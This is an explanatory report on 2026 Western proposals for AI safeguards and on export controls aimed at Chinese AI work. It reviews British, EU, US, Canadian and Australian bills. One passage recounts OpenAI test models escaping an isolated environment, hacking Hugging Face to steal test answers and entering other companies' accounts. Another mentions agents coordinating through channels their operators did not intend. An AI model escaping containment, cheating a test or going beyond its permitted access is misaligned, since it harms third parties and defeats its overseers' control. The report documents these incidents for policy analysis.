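# The Western debate over safeguards on AI research and restrictions on Chinese work on AGI

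## Two kinds of limit on AI research

Western governments are weighing two kinds of limit on advanced artificial intelligence. A safeguard is a rule that a government imposes on developers in its own country for safety, such as a ban, a licensing requirement, a compulsory audit, or a cap on how fast capabilities may grow. A restriction denies another country, in this debate China, something it needs for AI research. A government can adopt either, both or neither.

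The two choices are hard to make separately. A government that slows its own laboratories has to consider whether Chinese ones will use the time to catch up. People who expect this tend to oppose safeguards and favour restrictions. Others want restrictions because a longer lead would leave time for safeguards. Critics of both camps argue that restrictions destroy the trust that any joint slowdown with China would need.

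### What governments are trying to limit

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no agreed test for it, so informed people can disagree about whether a given system qualifies. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than any human. Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so an American official who uses the phrase may not mean ASI.

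A rule about something nobody can test for is hard to enforce, and lawmakers mostly target things an inspector can identify or count. These are frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and the inputs developers need to build them. One input is compute, the processing power for training and running models, which comes from specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs roughly 90% of the graphics processors used for this work worldwide, according to Hajdari's *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). Very few companies can build the machines needed to make such chips.

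A developer can also learn from models that already exist. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If the weights are secret, a rival can still train its own system on the model's answers, a technique called distillation. Developers also need skilled people and money. Chips and machines are probably the easiest of these inputs to police, since they are physical goods from a handful of suppliers. It is much harder to stop engineers from taking their knowledge across a border.

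### How an export control works

Most restrictions on China are export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, runs the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

Export control starts with the Commerce Control List, where BIS enters each item under a code that describes it and indicates which licence requirements apply. Listing an item does not ban its export, and some exports of listed items need no licence. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an exporter has to work out whether a shipment needs a licence from the item's classification, destination, recipient and intended use. The same machine may need a licence for export to China but not to an ally.

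If a licence is necessary, the exporter applies to BIS before shipping. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review the application, and each recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case goes up through a dispute process before BIS records the final decision. A licence can carry conditions, for instance on passing the technology to others. In 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 applications in an average of 62 days each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

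The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found weaknesses in this review. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) shows that the BIS branch responsible for licensing had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although yearly applications had grown from 24,782 to 37,943 by 2023. Defense officials also told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the departments had agreed on those conditions. BIS acknowledged five of these cases and said the conditions were redundant or did not fit the transaction. That may be right, but the other departments learned of the removals only when they looked up old licences as precedents.

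The last step in enforcement is punishment, which can include prison for individuals. In February 2026 BIS announced a penalty of $252 million, the statutory maximum, against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, for exports to a blacklisted buyer. A month later prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, as The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) notes. BIS also sends officers to check where goods have ended up, but it made only 1,840 such checks, in 73 countries, in the 2025 fiscal year.

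The legal boundary between a safeguard and a restriction is less clear than the definitions suggest, because export controls, which are aimed at other countries, can also stop a release at home. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the American AI company Anthropic suspended two of its newest models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls.

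### Companies, people and foreign factories

The Entity List, one of three additions to the basic scheme, names foreign organisations and people that the US government reasonably believes are involved, or at serious risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to its national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled goods, even when an unlisted buyer in the same country could get the same goods without one. Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million for exporting to listed parties in China.

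How much a listing hurts a company depends on how freely BIS grants licences. By BIS's count, the Biden administration issued more than 2,100 licences for listed companies, mostly for the chipmaker SMIC and the electronics company Huawei, while the Trump administration issued 16 in the last three quarters of 2025. BIS presents the comparison to flatter the current government, and it compares a full presidential term with nine months, but the drop is still very large. A related rule from September 2025 would automatically extend the list to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Washington suspended the rule that November after negotiations with China, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

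The deemed export rule covers the sharing of knowledge. If an employee of a California chip company shows a controlled design to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, American law treats the company as having exported technology to China, which requires a licence, even though nothing has left the building. A conversation can also count as an export. BIS rarely refused these licences, at least a few years ago. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* records that in 2020 BIS denied three of 482 licences for sharing technology with Chinese nationals. The rules also exempt published information and "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A university group that intends to publish its findings is therefore mostly exempt, while a company that keeps the same findings secret is not.

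The foreign direct product rule applies American export law to some goods that never enter the United States. For example, if a factory in Taiwan makes chips with equipment derived from American technology, and its owner knows that a wafer is for Huawei, the owner needs a licence from Washington to deliver it. Such a case must meet two tests, one for how the product was made and one for who will receive it. Global Compliance News (2022) describes the Entity List version as aimed at Huawei's companies. BIS has since written further versions, including one for supercomputers in China and another for chipmaking machines.

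### Why allies still decide for themselves

During the Cold War the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee, COCOM. Washington usually pressed for tighter limits, while France, Britain and West Germany often cared more about their exporters. In November 1993 the members agreed to disband it and move to "national discretion", under which no country could veto another's exports.

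Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, kept that principle. Participating states agree by consensus on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, and each then applies the lists through its own law. The WTO describes the commitments as political, not legal. Under the founding text, the decision to allow or refuse a transfer is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Because the lists require consensus, a single participant can hold up an addition.

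To stop an ally's companies from selling something to China, the United States has to persuade the ally's government or extend American law to cover those companies. It has done both at once. Ordinarily, a foreign product bound for China falls under American rules if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of its value. For certain advanced chipmaking machines, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has removed that threshold, so any controlled American part is enough, unless the exporting country has put the machines on its own control list. Japan did that in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. BIS concedes that the remaining gaps are of particular concern for chipmaking equipment and components.

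### How the two debates met

The first broad American controls on advanced chips for China date from 7 October 2022. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified them as a way to keep China from buying or making certain high-end chips with military applications. AGI was not part of the official justification.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by a critic of the controls, argues that they also grew out of work on AI safety. Researchers in that field had proposed governing compute to prevent misuse of AI by anyone. According to the essay, in 2021 and 2022 the idea narrowed to one state, China, and merged with a separate interest in Washington in technological choke points. This account is plausible but hard to prove, since an official can want to deny chips to an army without having read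 any AI safety research. The essay is more convincing about individuals. It recalls that in 2017 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Amodei has since become a prominent supporter of export controls on China.

The argument over safeguards became public in March 2023. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. The leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did Elon Musk, but the heads of the leading laboratories did not, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

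In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union backed the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on the risks, but they did not commit to any binding limits. China and the United States both signed, about a year after the United States had cut China off from the best chips.

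In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than earlier calls for safeguards, publishing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported on it.

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of its own models while testing how well they could hack. The test used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, with their refusals turned down and the safeguards for public use deliberately off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI (2026), they found an unknown flaw in the surrounding software, reached the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They then broke into its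 systems and took the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion in mid-July, and on July 21 OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and gone to the police. Nolan reports that days passed before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing. OpenAI later found that the models had also got into four accounts on other companies' services.

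The Hugging Face breach is strong evidence that a leading developer can fail to contain a model it is testing. It is weaker evidence about how models behave in ordinary use, because OpenAI had removed protections that customers' versions have and had asked the models to hack. According to OpenAI, the models were fixated on a narrow goal and had no wider aim. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's defenders ran a Chinese model on their own machines to help deal with the breach.

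On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories' main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The petition had more than 1,300 signatories by 4 August, when Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, became one of the members of Congress to endorse it. Bills and speeches on both sides of the Atlantic followed.

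Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reproduces a rough count by which the petition's signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The signatories were a small minority, but they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text, and OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the language far too soft for the danger.

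The signatories said they could not slow down alone because "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to. Washington could in principle solve this problem for the companies by holding them all to the same pace, but it has no such power over laboratories in China. Hajdari observed after the petition appeared that the Chinese government had so far shown no sign of wanting to slow down.

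## Proposals in Britain, the European Union and Canada

Britain's strictest proposed safeguard would make it a crime to build superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026, six weeks after the "Pacing the Frontier" petition appeared. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence for fear of human extinction, had drafted a bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a national ban as a first step towards an international agreement. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covers Sobel's bill and a similar one in the United States.

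### Defining superintelligence by what it could do

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an AI system as superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to overcome or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* quotes the almost identical definition in the bill that Sobel introduced. The definition does not depend on a comparison with human ability, a benchmark score or an amount of compute. This has an advantage, because a threshold based on today's training methods could soon be out of date.

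On paper, someone could apply this definition before such a system exists, because "can" means that a system would qualify through its abilities, before it had done any harm. In practice, somebody would have to prove those abilities, and nobody can run a test in which a model tries to defeat the army. Testers could see whether it breaks into a copy of a police network, but that covers only a small part of the definition. The result would also depend on the setting, because a model that is harmless on an isolated machine may be dangerous with internet access and money. A prosecutor with a half-trained model as evidence would have to rely on expert forecasts, and the defence would find experts who disagreed.

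The definition may also be too broad, because it does not require the system to act by itself. A hacking tool that helped criminals evade the police and cripple a vital service might count as superintelligence, though few people would call it that. An earlier amendment by Sobel did require autonomy. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

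The drafters partly avoided these problems by extending the offence to earlier stages of the work. It would cover anyone who develops superintelligence or "facilitates" its development, deliberately or with reckless disregard for the risk. Facilitating includes work designed to improve certain dangerous skills in an AI system and work on automating AI research. A court could therefore convict a developer without deciding whether superintelligence was close.

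### What counts as a precursor

The draft calls these earlier steps and inputs "precursors". Compute is the only input it names, though ministers could add others. It would not cap compute, but the main suppliers would have to record who uses their computing power, how much each customer gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report it.

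The listed skills are hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions against any "material" improvement in these skills, meaning one that an expert would consider meaningful. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding dangerous behaviour during training, and manage other abilities that could carry over into the listed skills.

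The requirement on other abilities could be very demanding. A model that gets better at writing software will usually get better at finding security flaws in it, so a strict regulator could make it hard to train any stronger general-purpose model in Britain. The draft offers some protection by requiring the burden on a developer to be proportionate to the risk. Ministers would also have to publish their evidence that the precautions go no further than necessary, and review that evidence at least every six months. But if a developer's work did lead to a material improvement, a court would presume there had been a substantial risk. The prosecution would then have to show that the developer had ignored that risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable person would not have.

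To address recursive self-improvement, the bill treats automating AI research more severely, as a separate crime with the same penalties as building superintelligence. The ban applies where an AI system determines or strongly influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A company could therefore let AI do most of the work as long as an employee signed off on every stage. The draft sets no standard for how well that employee must understand the work, and if models produce research faster than people can read it, the approval could become a formality.

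Individuals convicted of the main offences could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the model's weights destroyed. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence. Ministers would also have to set up a scheme that lets developers report accidental results without fear of prosecution. In the draft, the penalty for failing to take precautions refers to the wrong subsection.

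### Powers for ministers and duties abroad

The Home Secretary, who is responsible for policing and domestic security, would enforce the act. Inspectors could enter business premises, demand records and test a company's models. They could also forbid the company from watching the tests, which would make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them.

A suspension notice could halt a company's work if the minister reasonably believed that the company had broken the law or was likely to, and that the work might contribute to superintelligence. An emergency direction would not require any wrongdoing by the company. The minister would only need reasonable grounds to believe that one of the listed skills had reached, or was approaching, a level that put national security at material risk, and that the direction was necessary. The direction could last up to six months, and the minister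 could renew it after explaining the reasons to Parliament. This provision most resembles a power to pace development, although it would apply to one company at a time.

An offence would require a substantial part of the work to take place in the United Kingdom. An executive in California who directed a project in London could be guilty, but a project wholly in California would be legal.

The draft relies on diplomacy to make up for this. Ministers would have to seek a worldwide ban and hold an international meeting of ministers at least every six months. They would also have to prepare and regularly rehearse plans in case someone abroad was about to build superintelligence. The draft does not mention China. It requires Britain to work with the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, and lets ministers choose which other governments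 to work with. The treaty should allow its members to take measures "to induce the accession of non-parties". That phrase could cover trade benefits, or restrictions like those the United States already places on China.

### How the British government responded

Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a short slot to argue for a new law. Such bills rarely pass, partly for lack of parliamentary time, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government declined to support the bill on the day it was introduced but did not rule out narrower measures on national security, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

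Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement in 2027. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, the debate on its general principles, for 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further without government backing. The government also rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off an AI model in an emergency.

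The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the government's reasons most clearly in a statement the day before Sobel introduced the bill. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) reviewed the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government. In one incident, hundreds of AI agents had coordinated for several days through channels their operators had not intended. Narayan nevertheless thought that existing security practices and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He promised better guidance and £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents.

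Sobel, by contrast, called the same events an early warning and argued that delaying international talks would increase the danger. The two disagree mostly about what comes next. Narayan is probably right that better isolation would have stopped these particular models, but that is weak evidence about more capable ones, and the minister also accepted that containment would have to improve as models did. Later that month Narayan (2026) told a Commons committee that "the full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration.

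Pressure in Parliament continued through the autumn. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, announced that Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, would lead a Commons debate on restricting superintelligence on 26 October. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, gave the date as 19 November and called it the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber, so the October debate was probably postponed or held elsewhere in Parliament. Lake planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for Britain to lead international cooperation.

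The cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee offered a middle course on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to stop dangerous work. It proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill for the next parliamentary session, with a new regulator that could pause high-risk training, block a release or suspend a service. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. AISI can test models only if developers cooperate.

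The committee's plan would be easier to apply than Sobel's, because a regulator could act on a particular risk without deciding whether a system was superintelligent. But ministers would still have to make the hardest choice, which is how much risk is too much. The lack of risk thresholds is one of the ten gaps.

### Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact"

On 30 November Burnham went further than the government had before. Speaking to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, he quoted a letter received from AISI the day before. The institute said that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models. It believed that capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, but remained "highly uncertain". Burnham added that the national cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous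 six months combined. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript.

Burnham proposed four principles:

- People must be able to control AI, notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the laboratories.
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

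AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Britain wants other governments to accept these standards in a "Manchester Compact". G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also announced a new cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham.

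None of the four principles is a ban or a limit on pace, and a developer could satisfy the second and third while moving as fast as it liked. The first could be much stricter. A government that took it literally would have to stop any system it could not control, but Burnham did not say who would decide which systems those were. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked whether the laboratories would follow the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that some people in the industry had said intervention was needed.

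The plan includes China by default because China belongs to the G20. The United States is also a member, and because the G20 works by consensus, either country could block a compact. The United States may be the more immediate obstacle. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, contrasts Burnham's warning with President Trump's priority of beating China. In September, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

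British ministers also worry about competition, but they fear dependence on foreign companies more than defeat by China. In early December Narayan said he was "incredibly worried" about human extinction, LBC reported in *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. But he also argued that Britain could reduce the risks in the long run only by building AI at home, because the last wave of technology had left it "beholden to companies elsewhere". A ban on the most advanced work would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

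### What European law already requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already sets binding rules for the largest models. It regulates the risks of models that companies bring to the European market. On 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for pacing frontier AI development, but the Act was not designed to do that.

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not pose a systemic risk. Compute is a crude measure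 of danger, but developers can estimate it before training starts, unlike the outcome in Sobel's bill.

Developers of these models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the act gave the Commission powers to enforce them from August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and require a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

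The act treats research much more lightly. It exempts models built solely for scientific research, and it generally does not cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The boundary is unclear because the developer of a covered model must also consider systemic risks that arise from its development. Still, a company that built a very capable model and kept it for internal research could escape much of the law. This gap matters because a model can do damage before it is sold, as the unreleased system in OpenAI's July test shows.

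The act is a safeguard rather than a restriction on China, because it applies equally to Chinese and American developers that offer models in the EU.

### Canada and Australia

Canada's proposed general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. It would have imposed duties relating to "high-impact" systems, and it addressed harmful uses of AI without capping capabilities. Canada had set up its own AI safety institute two months before the bill lapsed. In June 2025, before the incidents of 2026, Evan Solomon, the country's first minister for AI, said the government would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the technology's economic benefits. As a member of the Five Eyes, Canada would still be among the first governments Britain had to consult under Sobel's bill.

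Australia moved closer to binding rules on 10 November 2026, when its government announced mandatory safety and security requirements for frontier AI companies operating in the country. Companies would have to report incidents promptly and let independent experts evaluate their models, and a new regulator would enforce these requirements. *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, describes how a parliamentary committee would fill in the details. It wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems. Companies that train their models abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.

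Under any reporting rule, companies may hide incidents if a report can lead to a fine. To address this, the Australian committee also recommended barring regulators from using certain compulsory reports to impose penalties. The proposal, which is not yet law, would leave regulators free to investigate independently.

A stricter Australian bill is politically similar to Sobel's. Andrew Gee, an independent MP, introduced it on 7 September. It would require shutdown mechanisms in certain advanced systems and stop construction of new AI data centres until Parliament puts safeguards in place. The Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* reports that much of the local concern was about water and electricity. Stopping construction in Australia would do little to slow laboratories that train elsewhere.

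### Can countries without the leading laboratories slow them down?

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. If Britain or Australia bans a kind of research, critics can argue that the work will continue abroad and the country will lose the jobs and expertise. It may also lose influence, since AISI's access depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests.

The objection is weaker for Britain than for most countries, because Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading laboratories, is based there and Sobel's bill would apply to it directly. DeepMind's American parent could respond by moving staff and projects abroad, so the ban would slow DeepMind most if other countries adopted similar rules.

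Supporters of a moratorium answer that a country can lead without having the most advanced AI. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt argues that even the leading military powers have a reason to agree to one, since they could lose control of their own armed forces' AI systems. He also recalls that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. That statement is encouraging about motives, but it doesn't solve the problem of getting companies and countries to act together.

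Britain has some advantages as a convener. It hosted the Bletchley summit, and AISI's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press. Other governments could use AISI's tests rather than trust a company's own results. But an agreement to slow frontier AI development would require far more of governments than the Bletchley Declaration did.

Control of a market gives governments a more direct kind of power. They can require a company that wants European or Australian customers to accept audits, wherever it trains its models. Few developers would want to give up a market as large as the EU, though Australia would be easier to leave. Even the EU has much less leverage over a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research than over products on sale, and less still over a Chinese developer with enough customers at home.

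## Proposals in the United States

Congress could directly regulate most of the laboratories that Britain and Australia can regulate only through their markets. By early December 2026, it had passed none of the bills it was considering. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most developed: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth proposal would ban the most advanced work altogether.

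The bills differ considerably in how early the government could intervene. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model leaves the same gap as the EU's AI Act and would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company.

### A ban and a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders (independent, Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat, Texas) announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before Sobel introduced the British bill. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, so it covers research as well as products. It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere, according to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

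*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, offers two definitions of superintelligence, and a system only has to meet one. The narrower definition, which resembles Sobel's, covers an AI system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. The broader one covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is closer to what most people call AGI. A campaigner could argue that models already on sale have a broad enough range to qualify, while a developer could reply that they still do many jobs badly.

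The pause would cover "advanced AI development" and would last until a new federal regulator, which MeriTalk describes as a cabinet-level agency, had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Congress would have to create the regulator and the president would have to staff it, which could easily take more than a year. Because the pause has no fixed end date, a president could lengthen or shorten it by appointing officials slowly or quickly.

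It is unclear how many members of Congress would vote for this, but the issue does not divide people neatly by party. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a right-wing strategist and former Trump adviser, both oppose data centres.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would evaluate the models. Because the approval requirement applies only to release, it would not stop a company from using an unapproved model for its own research.

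Senator Schiff argues for compulsory rules for the same reason the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories give, which is that companies can't slow down alone without falling behind. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports his view that there is "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary promises to last. Schiff also wants oversight that doesn't weaken the country's ability to compete with China.

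Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice, which is officially voluntary, into law. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". The argument is still plausible, because companies that saw export controls force Anthropic to suspend two models have good reason to cooperate. If the think tank is right, MONITOR would add less government power than it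 appears to, and might mainly make the existing process public and open to challenge.

A narrower bill, the American AI Security Act, would assign reviews to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to let the NSA examine covered models before release for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that a developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed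 agency could miss it and allow the release of a dangerous model.

### Evaluators inside companies and limits on growth

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main bills with sponsors from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft, but have not yet introduced it as a bill. They promised civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

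The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before "internal or external deployment". A new model would therefore be tested before the company used it for its own research, even if the company never planned to sell it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under this rule, Hugging Face could probably have claimed its costs from OpenAI. Liability would give companies a financial reason to contain their models without a regulator having to foresee each mistake. It works less well for the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay for damage far larger than its value, and there may be nobody left to sue.

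Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, mainly because it is the first to deal directly with pacing. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to Britain's AISI, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a certain level of meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

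A limit on capability growth would be hard to define. Capability has no agreed unit, and a model can improve sharply at hacking while its average score on a set of tests barely changes. Compute is easier to measure, but researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed limit would slow progress less each year. CAISI would probably have to use both kinds of limit and adjust them often.

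Hashim thinks the draft's biggest problem is its timetable. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If AI systems are already speeding up AI research, companies could train several generations of models in that time.

A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop later models by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The office presents the bill as a direct response to the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. Monitoring alone wouldn't slow AI development, but CAISI would need this kind of information to set the limits proposed in SAFE.

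### A regulator without binding safety standards

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

The July version shows how such a system can work. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and places heavier duties on bigger companies:

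- Every developer of such a model has to publish a report on its capabilities and risks and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also has to write and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it did.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, the developer has to hire a licensed independent organisation to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

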